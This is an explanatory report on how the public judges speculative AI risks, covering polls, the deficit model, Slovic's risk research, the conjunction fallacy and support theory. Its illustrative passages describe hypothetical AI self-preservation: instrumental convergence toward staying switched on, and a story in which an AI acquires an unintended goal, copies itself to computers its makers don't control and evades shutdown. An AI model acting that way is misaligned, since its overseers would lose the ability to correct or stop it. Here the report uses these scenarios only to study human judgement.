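# Public understanding of future AI scenarios and the grounding of lay risk judgements

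## What it means to have a grounded view of a future AI risk

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) cover things people have encountered, such as chatbots, as well as things that have never happened. The latter include whether AI will put most people out of work, whether it will one day wipe out humanity, and whether a machine could suffer. Pollsters, universities and governments have put such questions to very large numbers of people and found widespread concern. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, draw on a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies and note that many surveys assume respondents are familiar with AI instead of measuring their familiarity. The percentage of adults who fear extinction by AI may therefore not show what those adults had in mind or whether they had any basis for their fear.

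### What people are asked about

A lay person is someone with no professional expertise in AI or in forecasting. The line between lay people and experts is blurry, because people trained in machine learning don't always know the arguments about its risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, and 63% of them had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is a basic term in arguments about dangerous AI, and it refers to the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the figure is rough.

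A scenario is a description of a possible future event or development, and can range from one sentence to a full story. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, together with their worry about it.

Mass job loss, in which AI takes over paid work faster than people can find other work, is the closest of the commonly used scenarios to ordinary experience. Dreksler and colleagues report that most people in North America and Europe do not expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years, though people generally think AI is more likely to raise unemployment than lower it.

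In weapons misuse scenarios, a person or government deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack the computers that run a power grid. The danger comes from the user, because the system does what the user wants.

Loss of control means that a system pursues a goal its makers never intended and they cannot correct or stop it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden version, in which one decisive event causes the damage, from a slow one, in which smaller harms accumulate until society can no longer recover.

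If AI can suffer, it could be the victim of harm as well as the cause. This risk depends on whether an AI system can have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, including any capacity to feel pleasure or pain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is a survey of AI researchers and the public on this question. Among the specialists in Field's sample, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about, and 21% disagreed.

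Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Definitions vary, and the wording affects which outcomes count. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, writes of extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), conducted at Harvard, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A world where people live comfortably under machines they can never overrule fits the Harvard wording, but whether it fits Ord's depends on what thriving requires.

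P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people mean different things by "doom" and there is no standard method for estimating the probability. Estimates vary widely as a result. Field cites 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

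### Four tests

If experts can disagree that much, agreement with experts is a poor measure of whether a lay person's view is grounded. In this report, a judgement counts as grounded if it passes four tests: comprehension, consistency, responsiveness to reasons and, where anyone can check it, accuracy. As an example, an invented delivery driver called Colin answers an online survey question about how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, by 2100. He answers 5%.

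Comprehension means knowing what the scenario describes. Suppose Colin skimmed the second half of the question and pictured robots shooting people. An interviewer could detect this by describing a world where everyone is alive and fed but no parliament can switch off the machines in charge, and asking whether that fits the scenario. If Colin says no, his 5% estimate is for a different scenario from the one he was asked about.

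Consistency means giving equivalent answers to equivalent questions. A week later, Colin takes the same survey again, but now has to answer in the form "1 in X". He has learned nothing new about AI, yet he types 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, which is fifty times lower than his first answer. At least one of the two answers must be wrong by a factor of seven or more. (The error is smallest when the true probability lies midway between the answers in ratio terms, and each is then off by the square root of fifty, or about seven.) A consistency test can therefore expose an error even when nobody knows the true probability.

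Colin's view is responsive to reasons if good arguments change it more than bad ones do. Suppose he reads that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because a system that is off achieves nothing. On another day he reads only that a famous actor finds AI terrifying. If each text raises his estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%, he is reacting to the alarm and not to the argument. The weakness of this test is that somebody has to decide which arguments are good, and people who disagree about AI disagree about exactly that. Comparing a serious argument with a plainly empty one avoids most of this dispute. A respondent whose estimate doesn't change hasn't necessarily failed the test, since he may have known the argument already.

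Accuracy is the match between a judgement and what happens. Colin also thinks there is a 30% chance that his firm will run driverless vans within five years. A researcher could learn little about his accuracy from that one forecast, but with a hundred of his 30% forecasts, they could count whether about thirty came true. Researchers can't check forecasts of human extinction this way because there is no similar set of outcomes to count.

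### Why accuracy is so hard to test here

Most risk estimates rest on past frequencies. An insurer sets a driver's premium by looking at accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can learn little from either about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a matter of degree, since no reference class is ever clearly correct.

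They contrast this with asteroid risk. No one has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size rises. They can then extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen, and estimate how large one must be to cause a global catastrophe. This works because the system is purely physical, and there is no comparable curve for technological progress or government policy.

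People lack repeated feedback on future AI risks too. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the worth of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. A nurse who watches hundreds of patients get better or worse can meet both conditions. Neither experts nor lay people have had a similar chance to learn how building advanced AI turns out, because nobody has watched many civilisations do it.

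Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. If humanity survives to 2100, that single outcome barely helps to show whether 5% or 0.01% was the better forecast. The statistical problem is even worse when comparing forecasters with long track records, as the later section on forecasting discusses.

It is harder to form a grounded view of some scenarios than of others. Statistical offices count jobs, so forecasts of unemployment can eventually be checked against the data. Smaller incidents of misuse can be recorded before a large one occurs. But an AI could suffer without anyone being able to tell.

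For the extreme cases, the remaining tests can expose a bad judgement but cannot certify a good one. Colin might understand the question perfectly, stick to 5% in every format, weigh the arguments with care, and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that on this subject forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's. That may be right about the numbers, but it seems too strong about the judgements behind them, because a specialist can know the arguments far better than Colin does without having a better estimate.

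### The deficit view and its critics

Social scientists were arguing about lay judgements of risk long before AI, mostly in relation to nuclear power, vaccines and pollution. One long-standing view is that the public misjudges risks because it lacks knowledge, and that experts should supply that knowledge. Critics named this the deficit model. They usually have in mind the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), written by a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer.

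The group complained that some people seem to want nuclear power stations free from risk, when there is "no such thing as a zero risk". It noted that a 1 in 100,000 chance of deformity from whooping-cough vaccine caused considerable concern, while parents with a known genetic risk would often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having an abnormal child. It proposed better science teaching, more science in the media, and scientists who could talk to ordinary people.

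Bodmer's group was more careful than its reputation suggests. It expected wider understanding to improve decisions, but said explicitly that wider understanding would not automatically produce consensus. Brigitte Nerlich (2017) reread the report looking for the deficit model and found no denigration of the public. The group also observed that nearly all published surveys measured attitudes to science and hardly any measured understanding. Dreksler and colleagues now find something similar for AI.

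*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) pooled 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and thinking well of science. The correlation varied little between cultures and rather more between fields of science. *Science in society* (Sturgis and Allum, 2004) had already found that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes but that its effect depends on context. Both studies examined whether informed people like science more. They don't show that informed people judge risks better, which matters more for a grounded view of AI risk.

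For AI, more information might increase fear rather than reduce it. In Field's sample, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. But this evidence is weak, because most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and people who apply for one are likely to be worried already.

The best-known case against the deficit view comes from sheep farming. In May 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists first said there would be no effects, but in June ministers banned sheep sales for three weeks. A short ban seemed reasonable. Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that lambs excrete half their caesium about every twelve days. Officials had found lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram,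 and at that rate the animal would fall to the limit of 1,000 in about a week, provided it ate no more caesium.

But the lambs did eat more caesium. The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), traced the mistake to a model based on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of the grass. Hill soils are acid and peaty, so the caesium stayed mobile and kept passing from soil to grass to lamb. The last restrictions on the sheep ended in 2012, after 26 years.

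Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew things the scientists needed to know. In one experiment, researchers spread a caesium-binding mineral on plots of fell and fenced sheep in to graze them. The farmers warned that hill sheep, used to roaming, would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Wynne's larger claim is that people judge a risk message partly by how much they trust the institution behind it, and in Cumbria that institution had been confidently wrong and hadn't admitted it.

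British policy moved towards the critics' position. A House of Lords report in 2000, which the Royal Society described in 2026 as pivotal, criticised treating the public as a passive recipient of expert knowledge and called for dialogue. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, accept the critics' complaint about how experts see the public but think the polemic also confused the issue.

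The sheep case carries over to some AI scenarios better than others. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans re-examined the case and argued that the farmers were experts without certificates, whose experience gave them something to contribute. On their theory, the right amount of public involvement depends on who knows what, and is sometimes less than enthusiasts want. Colin is in the farmers' position when the scenario is driverless delivery, because he knows about the missing house numbers and the parcels that have to go over a side gate. Nobody, including Colin, has that kind of experience with superintelligent systems.

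Wynne's point about trust applies better to AI. Whether people will lose control of AI depends partly on how carefully companies and governments behave, so a low opinion of those institutions can be a reason for a high estimate. The deficit view applies only if someone has the correct answer. There was a figure to teach for whooping-cough vaccine, but estimates of p(doom) range from 0 to 99%. A teacher could therefore correct Colin's understanding of the scenario and the arguments, but not his number.

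### Slovic's psychometric research

The psychologist Paul Slovic took a different approach, psychometric research, which he summed up in *Perception of risk* (1987). In this research, people rate many hazards for riskiness and for qualities such as how new the hazard is, how much control a person has over it and how many people it could kill at once. Many of these qualities are correlated, and a statistical technique called factor analysis reduces them to two main dimensions. One is dread, which includes lack of control and catastrophic potential. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

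Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths fairly closely, but lay people's did not, even though lay people could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when a researcher asked for them directly. Their risk ratings also reflected other concerns. Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power first among thirty hazards, while the experts ranked it twentieth. On Slovic's reading, much of that gap comes from different ideas of what "risk" includes, and a person who minds a possible catastrophe more than the same number of scattered deaths is not making a factual mistake.

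Lay people worry less than experts about some risks. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom cites a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls of the time, the public ranked indoor air pollution such as radon much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. We would expect this from Slovic's dimensions, since a naturally occurring gas in one's own cellar inspires little dread.

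AI seems likely to score near the top of both scales. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) starts from the premise that AI is high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. If so, people would rate it as very risky almost regardless of how many deaths they expect it to cause.

Slovic's defence of the public applies to the weight people give a harm, but not to the probability they assign to it. This limit matters for surveys about AI because p(doom) questions ask for a probability. If Colin says that extinction by AI troubles him more than road accidents do, fatality statistics can't prove him wrong. But if he puts the probability of extinction by AI at 40% because the idea horrifies him, his dread has influenced an estimate that should reflect only likelihood.

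## What psychology says about judging imagined futures

The way a question describes an event can also shift a probability estimate, even when the person answering forecasts for a living. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Any future that contains both events contains the suspension, so the pair can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters gave the suspension 0.14% on average when they read about it alone, and gave the pair 0.47%. (These are geometric means, which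 keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, which means rating two events together as more probable than one of them. The forecasters made it again, by a smaller margin, when they gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. A group of 245 students also made it, giving a probability of 2.2% to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% to an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

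Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is, given its cause, than how likely the cause and effect are together. A diplomatic break looks fairly likely if Russia invades Poland, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But this design also allows a more charitable reading. The longer question gave a possible cause to forecasters who hadn't thought of Poland, and they could reasonably give a higher probability than colleagues who never saw it. The smaller gap for oil fits this reading, because anyone imagining a collapse in oil consumption would probably think of high prices unprompted.

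That explanation doesn't work when one person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher percentage. So at least some of the effect is a mistake.

### Longer stories

Suppose Colin, the delivery driver from the previous section, reads a five-step story about AI. A company hands its research over to AI systems, one system acquires a goal nobody intended, its makers miss the signs, it copies itself to computers they don't control, and they fail to shut it down. Say each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it. The chance that all five happen is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. But because each step seems likely once he has accepted the ones before it, Colin may end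 up thinking the whole story is likely.

The ending alone, that people fail to shut down an AI system, must be at least as probable as the whole story. If other chains of events add ten percentage points, the ending has a probability of 43%. Colin may still find it harder to believe than the story because it comes without an explanation. Adding a sixth step at 80% would lower the story's probability to 26%, but might make it more convincing.

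Tversky and Kahneman found that students tended to judge a crime more likely when its description included a motive. Given the statement that a fictional suspect had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, the share rose to 50%. The motive rules out every other reason for the killing, so adding it can only lower the probability.

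Thinking in stories can also make people underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman note that it favours outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. If AI could cause a catastrophe by twenty different routes, each improbable, one well-told story would cover only a small part of the total probability.

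### Listing the routes

Support theory deals with this problem of many routes. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed it in *Support Theory* (1994), and its starting point is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, explain the formula. A person has some sense of how strongly the evidence supports a description A, written s(A), and how strongly it supports the alternative B. The judged probability of A is then

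P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

According to the theory, people usually give a general description less support than a list of the cases it covers, and they give the list no more support than the total they give the cases when judging each one separately.

Suppose Colin's support for "AI catastrophe" is 5 and his support for "no AI catastrophe" is 95, so he puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%. A researcher then asks him separately about a catastrophe through deliberate misuse, through a sudden loss of control and through a slow one. If his support for these is 4, 3 and 3, each against the same 95, his answers are about 4%, 3% and 3%. They add up to about 10%, twice his first answer. If the researcher instead lists all three in a single question, their combined support is between 5 and 10, and his answer is between 5% and about 9.5% (10/105).

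Colin hasn't necessarily contradicted himself. If the routes overlap, for instance because misuse leads to a loss of control, he has counted some catastrophes twice and the separate answers should add up to more than the total. But if the routes can't overlap, 5% and 10% can't both be right.

The higher figure may be the better one. Koehler and colleagues suggest that a list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. If Colin was thinking only about misuse when he said 5%, the list corrected an omission. Their other explanation is that naming a route merely draws attention to it. In that case, Colin had already allowed for all three routes, and the list inflated his estimate.

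In their own experiment, Koehler and colleagues found inflated probabilities where forgetting is an unlikely cause. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that an invented student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. The probabilities participants gave for the four majors should have added up to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 had totals of 100% or less.

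The estimates for the four majors added up to more when the course suited social science students in general, as statistics does, than when it was something like modern physics. Evidence that fitted all four majors raised all four estimates, although the majors could not all become more likely. Similarly, a powerful new AI system fits stories of both abundance and ruin, so someone who hears about it might raise their estimates for both without lowering the estimate for anything in between.

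Later experiments found that listing examples of an event doesn't always make people think it more likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that typical examples made no difference and atypical ones made the event seem less likely. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", though the two mean the same. Sloman and colleagues attribute this to the examples displacing the more obvious diseases people would have thought of themselves.

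People also tend to judge an event more likely when its description gives varied examples rather than similar ones. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found this overall in four experiments with 1,115 people, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. A typical question asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month, with either varied examples, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, or similar ones, such as Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. By analogy, people might give a higher probability when a question mentions a pathogen, a power grid and a stock market than when it mentions three kinds of cyberattack.

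Listing the ways an outcome could happen can make it seem more likely, but adding a probability to each can make it seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants marked how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 when one flea was responsible and 61 when the text listed seven kinds of flea. When the text also gave each flea's own share of the 58%, the average dropped to 48.

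In another experiment, people judged a drug that caused headaches in 70.001% of users less likely to cause one than a drug that did so in 70%, because the text listed the route that added the 0.001% separately. A report that lists five routes to an AI disaster, each with a 1% probability, could therefore worry readers less than one that gives the 5% total.

### Picturing the event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll then asked 93 other students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game,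 but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event gave similar answers to those who only imagined it.

Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The review article *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) instead proposes that people imagine an event by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well the assumption fits what they know, and that some of the resulting confidence remains afterwards. If that is right, asking Colin to suppose that an AI system has escaped could raise his estimate even if he forms no mental picture.

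The availability account also implies that an event should seem less likely if it is hard to imagine. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) tested this with an invented illness. Some students imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches, and others with vague or internal symptoms, such as an inflamed liver. Picturing the familiar symptoms made the disease seem more likely, while struggling to picture the obscure ones made it seem less likely than it did to students who had only read about them.

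People can also use imagination to weigh a small probability. In two experiments reported in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. Imagining can also make a judgement more accurate when the facts are known. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research in which pairing facts about the pandemic with imagined consequences improved people's perception of the risk, although nobody can supply equivalent facts about extinction by AI.

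Fiction probably affects which AI futures people can picture. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars. The scholars felt that films, the media and technology companies mostly tell stories of AI takeover or miracle cures, and that these stories distract people from what AI can actually do. The study did not test the public, so it is evidence only of what scholars think about popular stories.

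Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* help people imagine losing control of AI, but may also make it seem as fictional as a superhero villain. A gradual loss of control, in which officials approve one more automated decision every week, is much harder to film. If Sherman and colleagues' result applies here, people may underrate this risk for that reason.

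### Distance, growth and death

Psychological distance is how far removed an event feels from a person's here and now. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman list four kinds: distance in time, in space, between people, and between what is certain and what is possible. They argue that people think about distant things more abstractly. An AI catastrophe in 2100 is both distant in time and hypothetical, so a person may think of it only as "something going wrong with technology". Trippenbach and colleagues make a related argument from research on memory, which shows that people remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so people cannot connect information about one to their own experience of it.

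Trippenbach and colleagues also think exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, is one reason *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public. The scenario describes in detail how AI systems speed up AI research. If a system's ability doubles every six months, it will be 1,024 times as great after five years. Someone who assumes the same gain every six months as in the first six would expect it to be 11 times as great. The bias affects highly educated people too, even when they know about it. Their explanation is plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues give no experiment in which people with a stronger bias found the scenario less believable. The bias would also mislead people only to the extent that AI progress keeps compounding.

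The remaining explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death hold on to their existing worldview and push the reminder away. A slogan about everyone dying might therefore fail because of its subject. The theory has less support than it used to, because the 21 laboratories in *Many Labs 4* (2022) failed to reproduce one of its classic results. It is also hard to reconcile with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues count as a success in mobilising the public. They reply that audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This may be true, but it would mean that the public's response depends mostly on how familiar the danger is, and little on fear of death.

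Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, take all three explanations from research on other subjects. They did test campaign messages about AI, which a later section covers. Their test could show that extinction messages did badly, but not which of the explanations was responsible, if any.

### Information and cultural values

The psychology so far treats people as broadly alike. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether people's values affect how they judge a technology's risks and benefits. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, suited the test because most Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Polls had found that the few who knew about it tended to think its benefits outweighed its risks, and some researchers expected support to grow as awareness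 spread.

Kahan and colleagues gave some participants hardly any information and others a short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks. Participants given hardly any information had similar views, whatever their cultural outlook. After reading the balanced account, people who favoured markets and respected hierarchy became more inclined to see benefits, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility became more inclined to see risks.

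This is further evidence against the deficit view, since the information was accurate and still produced no agreement. It also suggests that interpretations of earlier polls reversed cause and effect, since people who already liked new technology may have been the ones who read about nanotechnology.

It is less clear whether people judge AI in the same way. Many people now use chatbots and have opinions about the companies that make them, while Kahan's participants knew almost nothing about the technology they were judging. The comparison is closer for superintelligence or machine suffering. The division doesn't prove that either side reasoned badly, since Slovic's point about values applies here too.

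### Nordmann's objection

Some philosophers doubt that people should reason about imagined technologies like this at all. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann criticised a pattern he found in the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer claims, for example, that if we could stop ageing, then refusing someone the treatment might be as bad as murder. The "then" is shocking, so readers argue about it and stop questioning the "if". As a result, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed seems to be standing in the way of saving lives. Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce, and that imagined futures use up attention that real technologies need.

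Nordmann's slip from "if" to "then" resembles Tversky and Kahneman's proposed explanation for the Poland result. People judge the consequence as though its condition had already come true, and don't allow enough for the chance that it won't.

Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a ban on speculation would leave new science without ethical guidance until it was too late. Roache argued that ethical effort should go where it does the most good, whether or not the problem is current. Armin Grunwald, in *From Speculative Nanoethics to Explorative Philosophy of Nanotechnology* (2010), accepted part of Nordmann's criticism but defended thinking about remote possibilities as exploration that helps clarify concepts and what might be at stake.

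Roache has the stronger argument in principle, since preparing for a danger means thinking about it before it arrives. But someone has to judge which futures are likely enough to matter in order to direct effort where it does the most good, and the experiments above show how easily a story can distort that judgement. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate a probability.

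### What the theories predict about concrete AI scenarios

Suppose one group reads only that humans lose control of an AI system, and another reads Colin's five-step story with the same ending. If the conjunction fallacy is at work, the second group will rate the whole story as more probable than the first group rates the ending alone. Support theory suggests that the story will mainly raise the estimates of readers who hadn't thought of that route, and that a list of varied routes would raise estimates more than a single long story would. Sloman and colleagues' results suggest that a bizarre route could lower the estimate.

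The theories conflict on whether a near date makes a story more believable. Setting the story in 2029, in the reader's own town, reduces psychological distance and should make it feel more likely. But a near date also requires fast growth, which may make the story seem absurd to readers with exponential growth bias. If mortality avoidance matters, readers should resist a story that ends in extinction more than one in which everyone survives under machines they can't overrule. The imagination experiments could imply the opposite, because sudden mass death is easier to picture than a slow transfer of power.

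On Kahan and colleagues' account, the story might not change readers' average estimate at all, because some readers would raise their estimates and others would lower them, depending on how they feel about industry and regulation. A researcher who looked only at averages would then conclude that the story had no effect.

Even a clear rise in the average could mean either that readers learned of a route they had missed or just that they had a vivid picture in mind when they answered. A researcher could test this by giving a third group the ending without the steps, plus vivid but irrelevant details such as the colour of the server room. If this group's estimates rose as much as those of the people who read the five steps, it would probably mean that nothing readers learned from the steps had affected their answers.

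## What polls find, and how far the wording decides the answer

National polls usually describe an AI catastrophe in a single sentence, so respondents have to imagine the details themselves. In 2026 polls of Americans, the share who expected such a catastrophe, or worried about one, ranged from 27% to 73%. The questions differed so much that both figures could be right.

### The main polls

The lowest figure comes from an early-summer poll of registered voters by *The Argument*, an online magazine. In that poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September.

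Several other polls fall in between. One is *AI* (2026) by YouGov, which polls its own online panel. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another, by the London firm Public First for the news site *Politico*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* splits a September result by political outlook. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers harm of any kind, and Android Central (2025) reported on an earlier poll that YouGov ran for Yahoo.

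| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, as published or reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity one day | Most said likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 US adult citizens | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat concerned; 18% not sure |
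| *The Argument*, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | September 2026; Americans | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| *Politico*/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
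| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

### What "likely", "risk" and "concerned" measure

Colin puts the chance of extinction by AI at 5%. He wouldn't call that likely, so he would be in the majority in *The Argument*'s poll. He could reasonably tell *Politico*'s pollsters that the risk was significant, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. He would probably tell YouGov and Quinnipiac that he was concerned. He would look like a sceptic in the first poll and a worrier in the other three, though all his answers express the same belief.

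People's answers about how likely an outcome is reflect only the probability they give it, while their concern also depends on how bad they think it would be and how they feel about it. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about both likelihood and concern for nine possible causes of human extinction. An act of God came third for likelihood, with 62% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it. For AI the figures happened to be close, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern.

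"Risk" can mean either the probability of a harm or the probability and the harm taken together, and *Politico*'s scale mixes the two. "Almost certain" describes a probability, while "significant" could describe either. The headline figure also depends on which answers are counted. The top two answers alone put the share of Americans who see a serious risk at 37%, and adding "moderate" raises it to 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used the 63% figure, so its title counts people who answered "moderate" as terrified.

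Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with. The phrase "could potentially" means respondents need only think a threat to human survival is possible, and even a failed attack on humanity would count as a threat. Respondents may also have been thinking of human misuse rather than rogue machines. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

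The answer options matter too. YouGov's respondents could choose "not sure", and 18% did, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave none of the four main answers. If we drop respondents without an opinion, YouGov's 45% becomes 54% (45 out of 83) and Quinnipiac's 73% becomes about 74%. The gap shrinks from 28 points to 20, so the "not sure" option might explain some of it but not most of it.

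Some poll questions include a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on AI, polled 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could agree with that, and so could someone who took "significant harm" to mean mass unemployment.

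Researchers can also find little fear where pollsters find a lot, as the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano did in *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*. Such differences can come partly from how researchers summarise the answers. If we score YouGov's April answers from 1 for "not at all concerned" to 4 for "very concerned" and leave out the people who weren't sure, the average is 2.57, close to the midpoint of 2.5. From the same data, a newspaper could report that nearly half of Americans fear AI will end the human race, while a psychologist could report that the average American is only moderately concerned about it.

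### September 2026 as a test

In early September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Landymore reports that the researcher also claimed the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. A colleague's estimate that the chance of extinction was above 10% also reached a mass audience. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

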